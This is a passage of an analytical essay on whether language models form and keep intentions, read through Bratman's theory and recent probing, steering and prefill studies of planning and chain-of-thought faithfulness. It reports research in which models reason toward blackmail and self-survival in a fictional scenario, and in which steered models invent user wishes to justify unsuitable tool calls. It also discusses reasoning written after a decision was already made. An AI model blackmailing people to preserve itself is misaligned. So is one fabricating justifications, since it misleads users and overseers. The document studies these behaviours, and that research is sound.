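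The "BUT" is evidence of a conflict with a preference, and in Bratman's theory a preference is closer to a desire than to an intention. The traveller boarding her flight on Sunday may still wish she could go to Monday's party. Sonnet 4.5 had probably also been about to choose the other option, so the signal may partly reflect that mismatch. But if the model was about to make that choice, a few words in its reply were enough to make it argue for the opposite.

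Words placed in the reply don't always have this effect. When Wang and colleagues inserted reasoning for the option Opus 4.5 did not prefer, the model moved away from that option in 49% of trials. It didn't need to recognize the text as foreign to resist it. In about a quarter of trials, it resisted but said, when asked, that it had written everything itself. When the researchers prefilled the start of its answer instead, it more often did the reverse, identifying the words as foreign but following them anyway in 28% of trials.

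## Plans the model writes down and then reads

A model can also write its plan in the response, unlike a planned rhyme or a secret number, which can only last in activations that no reader sees. Suppose the model opens the odd-numbers proof with "First I'll check the case n = 1, then I'll show that each case gives the next." Those words stay in its context, so the model can't lose this plan the way it loses a secret number. But it may still do something else, or follow the plan only because text of that kind usually continues that way.

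### False first steps

Models trained to predict text should learn to take whole continuations into account, yet their activations usually predict only the next few tokens well. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, tried to explain this gap with Bayes' rule. Given a prompt I in some domain D, they suppose that the model favours a continuation s according to

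$$P(s\mid I,D)\;\propto\;P(I\mid s,D)\,P(s\mid D).$$

The last factor is the prior, the model's default expectation about sequences of this kind. The one before it measures how well a continuation fits the prompt. On their account, people write prompts in a language slightly unlike the model's own, so at first the model is unsure which continuations fit, and the prior dominates. As the model's own output fills the context, the uncertainty shrinks and the prompt takes over. A false first step is an opening that follows the prior instead of the prompt, and that the model corrects as it goes on. (The phrase occurs only in the title. In the text they call the pattern "biasing-then-debiasing".)

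In the first experiment, two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, guessed the heights of random British adults, 60 guesses in a row. Each model produced 69 sequences from different starting heights, always taking the most likely token. The researchers then fitted a linear regression from the activations h at one token to the number that appeared Δ tokens later:

$$y_{t+\Delta}=h_t\,\omega_\Delta+b_\Delta.$$

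They treated R² as a measure of the strength of planning. R² is the share of the variation in the numbers that the regression accounts for, and it fell steeply with distance. Next they fixed the distance at eight tokens, about three guesses ahead, and fitted a separate regression at each comma. R² rose as the sequence grew, to nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1 for Qwen.

These figures are hard to trust as a measure of planning. Each activation has several thousand components and there were only 69 sequences, so a regression can fit well by chance. The researchers describe no separate test sequences. A model that always takes the most likely token also tends to repeat itself, which would make the numbers late in a sequence predictable without any plan, as with the model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. Since nobody altered the activations, the experiment can't show that the model used the information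 the regression found.

The second experiment tested whether the source of the earlier numbers matters. The researchers drew 64 numbers from a normal distribution and had the model continue with 64 more. Then they showed it only its own 64 and had it continue again. They used seven means from −50 to 50, with 100 runs each. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after the real samples and 9.4 after its own. Its later numbers drifted towards the true mean, sometimes overshooting it first.

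The advantage of self-generated numbers is inconsistent, though. Llama's first number differed significantly between the two conditions for five of the seven means, but for two of those five it was further from the true mean when it followed the model's own numbers. For Qwen, none of the seven differences was significant.

If the Bayesian account is right, the model picks whichever continuation looks best at each step given the context so far. After a false first step, the plan shifts because the context has changed, not because the model has broken an intention. The model resembles the traveller who decides afresh each morning which day to fly, except that she now has yesterday's notes as evidence. Yan and colleagues tested number sequences, which contain no stated plan that a model could keep or break, and they leave open whether ordinary prose behaves the same way.

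### Carrying out a stated plan

In ordinary reasoning, sentences that state a plan strongly affect the final answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 chains of thought, mainly from one 14-billion-parameter model, on ten difficult mathematics problems. For each sentence, the researchers compared the final answers from 100 continuations that kept it with the answers from continuations that replaced it with a sentence of different meaning. Replacing a plan or an expression of doubt changed the answers more than replacing a calculation did. When the researchers instead forced an immediate answer after each sentence, calculations had the larger effect. Both results make sense if the plan determines which calculations the model does, and those calculations then produce the answer.

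The model also seems to refer back to its plans. Some attention heads concentrated on a few earlier sentences and attended more to plans, doubts and checks than to calculations. Disabling these heads reduced accuracy more than disabling randomly chosen ones.

A plan can influence a response without the model carrying it out. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open models write a plan for a task and then act with the plan in their context, choosing one action at a time and observing the result. A run passed if a program found that every step it could score happened in the planned order, with extra actions allowed in between. The table shows how often runs passed for household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld), web browsing (Mind2Web) and software repairs (SWE-bench).

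| Tasks | Model | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 27% | 37% | 21% | 0% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6-35B | 24% | 37% | 10% | 1% |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4-26B | 22% | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 45% | 39% | 31% | 10% |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6-35B | 36% | 32% | 18% | 9% |
| Mind2Web | Gemma-4-26B | 28% | 25% | 13% | 13% |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 25% | 26% | 16% | 21% |
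| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6-35B | 24% | 22% | 14% | 6% |
| SWE-bench | Gemma-4-26B | 12% | 13% | 4% | 6% |

(Rates were higher on a fourth set of web tasks, but the paper's text and table give different figures for it.)

Pass rates would fall with plan length even if the plan guided every step equally well, because one missed step fails the whole run. If each step has an 80% chance of passing, a five-step plan passes 33% of the time and a nine-step plan 13%. DeepSeek's results on Mind2Web are close to that. Gemma's pass rate on ALFWorld falls much faster than a constant chance per step would predict, so each step seems less likely to pass in longer plans, perhaps because they belong to harder tasks.

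The low rates also reflect departures that a good planner would make. An agent that finds the mug on the table has no reason to search the cupboard, but the program can't distinguish this reasonable change of plan from neglect. People find the scoring hard too. On 100 ALFWorld runs, agreement between two human judges was only 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

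Oota and colleagues also tested software that guides the model through its plan step by step. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded in 48% of tasks when the plan was only in its context, 56% when the software held it to a fixed plan, and 63% when the software let it revise the remaining steps after each one. The set-ups differ in more than how strictly they hold the model to its plan, so the gains may have other causes. Still, the software plays the same role from outside the model as the separate store of intentions plays inside Bratman, Israel and Pollack's artificial agent.

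Models may be better at carrying out short plans for a single reply. *AURAL* (2026), a paper on speech models, used an automatic judge to compare the plan in the reasoning with the reply in 300 dialogue examples. The judge rated the plan as fully carried out in 91% of them, compared with 6% when the researchers paired the reasoning with a random reply. But the check was meant to test whether such reasoning is useful as training material, so the examples may show what the designers wanted a model to learn, not how often a model follows its own plans.

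The random pairing is a useful control, because a model can do what its plan says without relying on the plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of agents repairing software. In most runs, the researchers gave the agent a plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it, and test the patch. When they removed the plan, the agents fell back on workflows from their training, which overlapped with the plan to varying degrees. If an agent would have tested its patch anyway, the test isn't evidence that it follows plans. Oota and colleagues' rates have no baseline for how often a model would do what its plan says without relying on it.

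In the same study, repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and improved success, even though the original plan was already in the prompt. So a plan can become less effective while it is still in the context.

### Deleting or contradicting the plan

If a plan depended only on the sentence that states it, deleting that sentence should remove the plan. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this on four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where the model may decide to blackmail someone. They removed a sentence from the reasoning, let the model continue, and intervened again whenever the same content reappeared. Statements about the model's own survival disappeared after about one to four interventions. Important planning statements were harder to remove, but when they stayed out of the reasoning, the final decision changed much more.

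Deleting a sentence also deletes its activations, so a plan that returns must come from the text before it. The model may have already settled on the plan before writing it down, or the situation that made the plan attractive may still have been in the context and led the model to the same plan again. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Its estimate of the plan's effect is also uncertain, because the runs in which the plan never returned aren't representative. A run that never mentions a plan for blackmail is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever effect the deleted sentence had.

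Inserting a sentence into a model's reasoning can easily change its next decision. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a model had to walk through a grid, fetch a key and open a door, reasoning before each move. The researchers interrupted the reasoning, added one sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, and forced it to pick a move. The model switched in every case where its probability for the eventual move had been below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability had been at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases. The experiment tested only choices of a single next move, so it doesn't show how well a longer plan would hold up.

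The added sentence appears in the model's own reasoning, where it reads like a conclusion already reached. A traveller who planned to take a cab but found "take the bus after all" in her own handwriting might sensibly assume that she'd had a reason. If she dropped the plan because someone else said, without giving a reason, that the bus was right, she had hardly made up her mind in the first place.

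Models can be more resistant once the reasoning is complete. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, added a line to the end of finished reasoning that declared a different answer to a difficult science question. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 adopted the new answer 17% of the time, and 43% of the time when the researchers supplied a plausible justification. Four of the six models adopted the new answer more often when it was justified, while the two smallest did so less often. The edits concern answers rather than plans, but the larger models showed something like the stability Bratman describes, since they changed their answers more readily when given a reason than when given a bare assertion.

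### Whose plan is it?

One can argue that a written plan is a real commitment, because people's commitments often depend on notes. Suppose a traveller with a poor memory writes "fly home Sunday" in her diary, reads it every morning, and arranges her week around it without reconsidering whether Sunday is best. She intends to fly on Sunday, even if she wouldn't remember the plan without the diary. Some philosophers hold that a notebook someone consults and trusts like this is part of that person's memory. In Bratman's theory, too, a state is an intention because of the role it plays. If the words "by induction" lead the model to set up the right notation and keep it from starting other proofs, it seems arbitrary to require a second copy of the plan in the activations.

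The reply is that following a text differs from being committed to what it describes. After "First she checked the case n = 1", a model will probably describe the second step of the proof next, though the plan belongs to a character. The traveller's diary matters because she wrote it to record a decision and treats the question as settled. If she would board the plane just as readily after reading a stranger's note, her decision no longer explains why she boards.

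One test is whether the model treats its own plan differently from the same words supplied by someone else. In the strictest version, a researcher prefills exactly the plan that the model would have written. The activations are then the same as if the model had written it, so we know in advance that the model will be equally committed to the plan in both cases. Any difference found in other versions of the test must come from how the text presents the plan, or from how well the plan fits what the model was about to write.

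An experiment could separately vary whether a plan is presented as the model's own and how likely the model was to write it. To test the first, a researcher could put the same plan either in the model's reply or in the prompt as a colleague's notes, followed in both cases by an equally good alternative. If the model kept to the plan longer in its own reply, presenting the plan as the model's own would matter. To test the second, the researcher could prefill the reply with a plan to which the model had given a probability of either 0.6 or 0.05. If the model kept to both plans equally, the text would be what kept it to them. If it abandoned the unlikely plan sooner, something besides the text would be supporting the likely one, though that might only be the considerations that made it likely in the first place.

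Existing experiments come close to this test but don't quite perform it. Asvin G. and Lindsey had five chat models read answers to the same 20 prompts, and each model was more certain of the next word in its own answers than in any other model's. Llama's base version showed no such difference. Chat models therefore process their own text differently, but greater certainty about the next word doesn't show that they hold to a plan.

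Other results suggest that how well inserted text fits the model's reasoning and preferences matters more than who wrote it. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into the blackmail reasoning that expressed doubt, raised alternatives or otherwise discouraged the plan. These sentences had no effect on the next stretch of reasoning in 26% of cases when other models had written them, 28% when the same model had written them in other runs, and 11% when the model had generated them at that very point. In the preference tests by Wang and colleagues, a model's odds of turning away from inserted text were 6.5 to 32 times higher when the text opposed its preference than when it agreed.

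Xiong and colleagues tested each model on its own drafts and on drafts by other models. A model more committed to its own reasoning should be less likely to adopt an altered answer when the rest of the draft is its own. On the science questions, all six models adopted the altered answer somewhat more often in that case. On an easier set of factual questions, three did so more often and three less. The drafts also differed in content, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of authorship, but it gives no sign that models are more committed to reasoning they wrote themselves.

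A model could be committed to a plan even if it treats its own plans the same as plans someone else placed in its reply. People commit to plans that others made. A traveller may let her spouse choose the flight and be as settled on it as if she had chosen it herself, but she had to accept the choice and could have refused it. The corresponding question for a model is whether it takes up a plan because the plan suits the task, or would take up any plan placed in its reply.

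## Decisions readable before or early in the written reasoning

When a model writes "I'll look up the weather" in its reasoning, it may be making the decision at that moment or stating one already encoded in its activations. To tell which, researchers train probes on activations from before the reasoning starts or from partway through it.

### Whether to call a tool

Many models can call tools, which are functions such as a weather lookup or a salon search. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied how two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decide whether to call a tool. Each prompt contained a user's request and a list of available functions. Sometimes a function suited the request, and sometimes none did or the user had left out a detail that the function needed.

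The researchers measured their probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Just before the first token of reasoning, the AUROC was above 0.9 for both models on both sets of test prompts, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. About 5% of the way into the reasoning it dropped, but it was close to 1 again by the end. The choice the probes predicted before the reasoning matched the one they predicted at its end more than 80% of the time.

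Each probe reads the activations at a single token, so the drop doesn't show that the models reconsidered the decision. A decision stored at the end of the prompt would stay in the cache even if the activations at later tokens didn't encode it.

What the probe detects before the reasoning is less clear. If a user asks for a song and the only available function sets the volume, anyone who reads the prompt can guess that the model probably won't call it. Esakkiraja and colleagues report no comparison with a classifier given only the prompt text. One of their prompt sets also combined two collections, one of requests with no relevant function and one of solvable requests, so a probe could have done well by learning to distinguish the collections.

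They then averaged the activations before the reasoning, separately for prompts that led to a call and prompts that didn't, and steered the model by adding or subtracting the difference. The table shows how often this changed the choice at the highest steering strength. Each number is based on 100 prompts.

| Model | Prompt set | Calls prevented | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
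| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The researchers give the range as 7% to 79%, though the lowest rate at full strength is 11%. Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no choices, so the effect is specific to the original direction.

But the steering stayed on while the models read the prompt, wrote their reasoning and made the choice, so the results can't show that the state before the reasoning determined what followed. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned first. On When2Call, the rate of induced tool calls was 62% with reasoning and 29% without, perhaps because reasoning gave the steering more tokens to act on. A cleaner test would steer only at the last token of the prompt, so that any later effect had to come through the key-value cache.

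### Reasoning that justifies a flipped choice

In one example, a user tells Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available function sets the volume. Without steering, the model explains that it can't play songs. When steered towards calling a function, it writes that the function adjusts volume, concludes that the user must want this, and sets the volume to 100.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged how steering had changed the reasoning. They agreed on 58 of the tool calls that steering had induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of these, the model made up something to support the call, such as a default value or a wish the user had never expressed. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it. The judges also agreed on 27 of the calls that steering had prevented, 18 of which mainly showed longer hedging. For example, when asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the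 steered model questioned whether the city needed a state after it and ended by asking the user for more information.

The difference may arise simply because a function call needs values for its parameters. A model steered into an unsuitable call has to make some up, while a model steered away from a call can nearly always find a detail that the user left out. The call itself therefore requires some invention, which needn't be an attempt to justify a decision already made. The volume example goes beyond this, since the model had just written that the function didn't fit.

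Steering did not change other choices. When a user asked for the weather in Quintana Roo, a Mexican state, Qwen3-4B wrote 3.6 times as much as usual, including doubts about whether the function accepted states, but still made the same call. But the request still gave good reason to make that call, so the model may have repeatedly reached the same conclusion without retaining an earlier decision.

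### Whether to speak

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) examined a different choice and found nearly the opposite result. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and had to decide whether to say something helpful, such as correcting a wrong fact, or stay silent. Before the reasoning began, a probe predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier that used only the words of the conversation reached 0.631, and the difference was within the margin of error. The probe's AUROC was still between 0.64 and 0.68 when measured a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, but it reached 0.976 at the end.

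Different controls probably explain part of the contrast. Mendi and Bent compared conversations of the same kind with each other, because a probe trained on a mixture can succeed by recognizing the kind of conversation. They also included a text-only comparison, which the tool study lacks. With the same controls, the early figures for tool calls might also fall, by an unknown amount.

The choices also differ in that the prompt often makes it plain whether a function suits a request, whereas judging whether a remark would help a conversation takes some thought. When Qwen3-8B had to choose without reasoning, it spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, so it is very unlikely to have held a good decision about each conversation before it started to reason.

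The type of probe may also matter. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that probes reading a single token were close to chance at predicting answers partway through a chain of thought, while probes that combined activations from many tokens succeeded. Mendi and Bent read single tokens, so their flat stretch may be partly due to the type of probe they used. That wouldn't explain the low figure before the reasoning, since a single-token probe worked well there in the tool study. But Mendi and Bent did find a modest signal beyond the text before the reasoning when they used complete conversations instead of shortened ones.

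The probe's high AUROC at the end of the reasoning may come from reading the conclusion, which the reasoning has usually stated by then. The AUROC was even higher, 0.997, at the end of the prompt for a version of the model trained to decide without reasoning. But that version's next token was the decision, so this result doesn't show how long a decision lasts.

A task in which the model fetches a key in a grid falls in between. Okcu and colleagues interrupted gpt-oss-20b's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. The move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. Its preferred move changed six times on average, then stayed the same from about the halfway point. When the text also stated a choice, the statement typically came 523 tokens after the preference had stopped changing. But the last change can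 only be identified afterwards, and the earlier test with inserted sentences suggests that the preference may have stopped changing only because nothing disturbed it.

### The commitment boundary

Similar methods can track how an answer forms. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut a finished chain of thought after each sentence and made the model answer at once. Let X_i be the question with the first i sentences of reasoning and the demand for an answer. The step confidence is the probability of the model's most likely answer at that point (in practice, of the answer's first token), and the commitment boundary i* is the step where this confidence rises most:

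$$p_i=\max_a P(a\mid X_i),\qquad i^*=\arg\max_{1\le i\le n}\,(p_i-p_{i-1}).$$

They also set a threshold halfway between the model's confidence without any reasoning and its confidence after all of it. When confidence is above the threshold, the model's current answer is a "final guess" if it matches the answer it eventually gives and a "mid-guess" if it differs. Below the threshold, the model has no guess.

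In an invented example, a model has to add up the first 20 odd numbers. The correct answer is 400, and adding up the first 20 whole numbers instead gives 210.

| Step | Last sentence so far | P(400) | P(210) | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no reasoning) | 0.10 | 0.20 | |
| 1 | The numbers from 1 to 20 add up to 20 × 21 / 2. | 0.08 | 0.70 | +0.50 |
| 2 | But the question asks only for odd numbers. | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
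| 3 | The first n odd numbers add up to n². | 0.90 | 0.03 | +0.60 |
| 4 | Check with three: 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. | 0.93 | 0.02 | +0.03 |
| 5 | So the answer is 400. | 0.97 | 0.01 | +0.04 |

The model's confidence starts at 0.20 and ends at 0.97, so the threshold is 0.585, halfway between them. The model has an intermediate guess of 210 at step 1 and no guess at step 2. Confidence rises most at step 3, which is therefore the boundary, and the last two sentences hardly change anything.

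The example also shows a weakness in the formula, since the biggest rise marks a commitment only if the model keeps the answer afterwards. If the probability of 210 had reached 0.85 at step 1, the biggest rise would have been there, and the "boundary" would have marked an answer that the model dropped one sentence later. An appendix to the paper describes the step confidence as the probability of the final answer, which would avoid this problem.

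Scalena and colleagues tested three models on four sets of mathematics, logic and science questions. In the real data, confidence mostly stayed above the threshold after the boundary. The transition was usually sharp in gpt-oss-20b, where the biggest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second biggest. That model reached the boundary after 43–68% of its reasoning, depending on the question set, while Gemma 4 26B reached it after only 13–23%.

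The selection of examples favoured large rises in confidence. The researchers left out questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and questions where reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5. Confidence therefore had to rise substantially in the remaining examples, though it could have risen over many sentences. A sudden rise could also occur just because a sentence states the result and the model copies it when asked for an answer. Okcu and colleagues guarded against this in the grid by leaving out all reasoning after the first mention of a chosen move, and their curve barely changed.

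If a model has already settled on an answer, it can stop reasoning early. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognize final guesses from the model's activations, without interrupting the model. On mathematics questions, stopping gpt-oss-20b at the probe's first signal cut 39% of the reasoning and kept 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row cut 26% and kept 98%. When two signals were required, the median reduction ranged from 6% to 55% across all the models and question sets.

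A stricter definition can put the boundary much later. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a study of arithmetic, defines the commitment boundary as the point from which every forced answer is correct. Models could often give the correct answer straight after the question, but then lost it during the reasoning and became reliably correct only near the end.

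### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of predicting the final answer from part of the reasoning: a probe, a forced answer, and a second model that read the text and named an answer only if the reasoning had reached one. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

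On the easier questions, the probe and the forced answer did well from the beginning, and the model reading the text caught up later. On the harder ones, all three started near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between how the probe and the text reader improved over the course of the reasoning was 0.417 on the easier set and 0.012 on the harder one. GPT-OSS 120B showed a smaller contrast between the two sets, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

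Two of DeepSeek-R1's responses illustrate the contrast. Asked what "New World Order" meant, the model went through all four options three times, while the probe gave the same answer a probability of more than 90% from the first step. When the model was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. About 38 steps in, the model wrote that the two versions differ, and the probe's prediction changed to another option.

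Boppana and colleagues call reasoning of the first kind "performative". The word suggests that the model is putting on a show, which goes beyond the evidence. They instructed their text reader not to work out the answer itself, so its delay shows that the text had not yet stated a conclusion, not that the model was hiding one. A student who already knows an answer but has to show the working would produce the same pattern.

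Scalena and colleagues found that model family affected the boundary's position more than difficulty did. They left out every question that a model could answer without reasoning, which helps reconcile their finding with that of Boppana and colleagues, who saw the earliest answers on such questions.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found a similar split in five smaller models without specialized reasoning training. When the question was whether a sentence contained an anachronism, a probe at the last token before the reasoning predicted the yes-or-no answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.988 in every model. On logic puzzles, where reasoning helped most of the models, the AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

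Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, examined the reasoning of nine open models. At each step, they estimated the probability of the correct answer from the model's activations and counted anything above 0.3 as commitment. They then checked whether the text had mentioned the answer yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches they classified, the internal probability hardly changed, which they take as a sign that the model had settled on an answer and kept writing.

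These measures are rough. They track only the correct answer, so a model that has settled on a wrong one counts as uncommitted. The text counts as having reached the answer as soon as it mentions it, even to reject it. A mismatch with a steady probability could also mean that the text has named the answer but the activations still give it a low probability. So 58% is at best an approximate figure for reasoning after a decision. Li and colleagues also found that reasoning tended to improve accuracy most on the question sets where text and activations agreed least, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models reason more openly when they need to. But that correlation depends heavily on one planning task.

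### Settling on an answer and settling on an action

When a model settles on 400 as the sum of the first 20 odd numbers, this resembles forming a belief, because the sum is 400 whatever the model does. The model should base the answer on evidence and always be open to changing it if new evidence appears. Settling on whether to call a weather tool resembles forming an intention, since the call happens only if the model makes it.

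The traveller believes that her flight leaves at seven, and she intends to be on it. If two flights suit her equally well, she can pick either and stop comparing, but she can't pick which departure time to believe in this way. Once she has chosen a flight, it is sensible not to reconsider when she hears of a slightly cheaper seat. But if the departure board shows eight, it would be foolish to keep believing seven because she had already made up her mind.

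A stable answer is weaker evidence of an intention than a stable choice of action, since the model may just have worked out what is true. Writing an answer is also an action, and normally the model writes the answer it believes. But if someone asks it to lose a quiz on purpose, it might conclude that 400 is correct and decide to write 210.

In two of the experiments, information about the situation was readable before the choice. Before gpt-oss-20b began to reason in the grid, a probe could detect with perfect accuracy whether it was carrying the key, while its preferred move was still changing often. In a few failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then chose to walk into it. In the conversation study, Mendi and Bent also trained a probe to identify which of five kinds of help a conversation called for. It scored 0.506 before the reasoning and 0.335 at the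 end, where chance is 0.20. The choice to speak became readable only late. These facts about the situation are in the prompt, so finding them early mainly shows that the models had understood what they read, but it also shows that a model can register the situation before it settles what to do.

In the tool study, it is hard to tell whether the probe detects a decision or only the facts in the prompt that predict it. If none of the available functions plays music, that fact nearly determines what the model should do, and a probe trained to predict tool calls could do well by reading it alone. Researchers could instead use requests where both choices are equally good, such as a sum that the model can do with or without the calculator provided. They could then apply the regeneration argument from the guessing games. If the model used the calculator in half of its responses to the same prompt,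 it had not decided in advance.

### What the rest of the reasoning does

A model's reasoning can still matter after it has decided what to do, because an intention settles the end and leaves the means open. Without steering, Qwen3-4B's reasoning about Quintana Roo seems to deal with the means. The model works out what to enter as the location, writes that the user hasn't chosen between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and uses the default. A probe for "call or no call" would register no change during these sentences, though they determine what the call will return. The sentences fit an early intention to call the tool, but they would also fit a model that had read the function's description and was filling in its fields one by one.

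Once the answer is settled, the model has less to work out, and much of its reasoning after this boundary is checking. Scalena and colleagues call this later reasoning "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has no effect on the answer. To test this, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they changed the same share before it. When they changed half of the numbers, the figures were 72% and 27%.

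The two conditions are not quite comparable, because the model could still read the intact earlier reasoning when the errors came after the boundary, whereas the researchers removed all the later text when the errors came before it. That text may have included checks that would have corrected the errors. Changing half of the later numbers also altered more than a quarter of the answers, so the model does use the later text to some extent.

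A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, but it may still have been worth making. To find out, researchers can plant a mistake just before the boundary, let the model continue writing, and see whether it detects the mistake. How models behave when they backtrack and change an answer is a separate question.

Li and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence that some later text is unnecessary. When they took steps where the internal probability was steady and replaced them with text from elsewhere, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance. Replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered accuracy more.

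The reasoning measurably influenced the decision whether to speak. When Mendi and Bent kept only the first half of the reasoning, 27.7% of the choices changed, compared with 40.3% when they replaced all of it with meaningless filler of the same length. The content of the first half therefore preserved some choices, even though the probe could not yet read the choice there.

An answer that can be read early may also do little to constrain what follows. On the anachronism questions, the models in Cox and colleagues' study usually gave the same answer when an ellipsis replaced their reasoning, so they didn't need the reasoning to reach it. Yet when the researchers supplied flawed reasoning for the opposite answer, every model changed its answer more than half the time, often abandoning the one the probe had found before the reasoning.

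Cox and colleagues could also change answers by steering. In one case, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and drew the conclusion that followed. Here too, the steering acted on every token of the reasoning, so it may have produced the false premise directly. The example therefore doesn't show that the model decided on an answer early and then invented a fact to support it. At high strengths, random directions of the same size changed up to about half of the answers, although the probe's direction always changed more.

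### Decision or forecast

In the invented example, the model would answer 210 if someone stopped it at step 1. A probe trained on final answers might still predict 400, because models usually get such questions right in the end. The probe would be correct about the final answer but not about the model's current one. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) draws this distinction for correctness. It defines the "commitment" as the probability that the answer the model would give now is right, and the "verdict" as the probability that its eventual answer will be right. Probes trained on how a chain of thought ends estimate the verdict. Forced answers come closer to measuring the commitment, though the demand for an answer may itself produce one when the model would otherwise have left the question open.

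A probe may also pick up something more short-lived than either. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave models puzzles with several named candidates. They looked at the token just before the reasoning first mentioned a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. From the same activations, they trained one probe to predict the candidate the model was about to name and another to predict its final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, compared with 18.6% for guessing. The final answer became readable only as the model was about to write it, with accuracy at chance sixteen tokens before, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

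Han and colleagues found the reverse when they tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with a probe that combined many tokens. The final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. One possible explanation is that the answer to a recall question may be available from the start, while the answer to a puzzle has to be worked out. But the model, the questions and the probe all changed at once, and the researchers say they can't tell which made the difference.

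A direction that predicts a model's output well may not produce it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a model's activations into features as the model judged whether statements were true. There was little overlap between the features a probe relied on most and those that most affected the model's output. Removing the shared features changed the output far more often than removing features that only the probe used. A probe that predicts a tool call before the reasoning could likewise rely on features that have little effect on the call.

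## When a change of course is compatible with having had an intention

In the odd-numbers proof, the model writes that it will use induction, starts to, and then finishes by adding up differences. Whether this is evidence against an earlier intention to use induction depends on why the model changed course. People drop intentions for good and bad reasons, forget them, and correct mistakes in carrying them out. Philosophers have worked out how several of these cases differ.

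### When to reopen a settled question

Bratman imagines someone who has decided to see a play instead of going to a piano concert. If she learns that she can't get in, she has to reconsider. If she hears that the play is even better than she thought, she has another reason to go and normally no need to reconsider. If she finds that the tickets cost more than she expected, though she can afford them, or that a string quartet is playing nearby, she might reconsider but doesn't have to.

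Suppose she would choose the quartet if she thought it over. Thinking it over takes time, and if she has arranged to meet a friend at the theatre, she would have to change that plan too. The time and effort may outweigh what she would gain by switching. She can't work this out every time, since deciding whether to deliberate also takes deliberation, so she mostly relies on habits of reconsidering in response to some kinds of news and not others. Bratman judges such habits by how well they serve a person in the long run, including whether friends can count on her to turn up. If her habits are good, she can be reasonable in seeing the play even though she would reasonably have chosen the quartet had she reconsidered. But if it is obvious to her that switching is worth the trouble, she should reconsider, unless she has reason to distrust her own judgment.

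Bratman contrasts this view with one suggested by Donald Davidson, who compared an intention to an interim report on what seems desirable given one's present beliefs. If an intention is only that, there is no reason to keep it once those beliefs turn out to be wrong. On both views, a model halfway through an induction proof should stop if it learns that the exam forbids induction. If it learns instead that another method would save one line, its intention should change on Davidson's view but usually survive on Bratman's.

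Bratman's argument that deliberation uses limited resources applies more clearly to a language model's written reconsideration than to its silent reconsideration. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token whether or not it compares methods again, so avoiding silent reconsideration may save little. Writing out the comparison takes extra tokens, and abandoning a proof by induction wastes the lines already written for it.

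Bratman also conjectures that designers of artificial agents can choose the habits that work best overall, even if these habits sometimes keep the agent on an obviously worse course. A reflective person would find it hard to endorse such a habit when she could see that it was about to lead her to a worse choice. Training might likewise give a model habits that keep it on a course a reasonable person would abandon.

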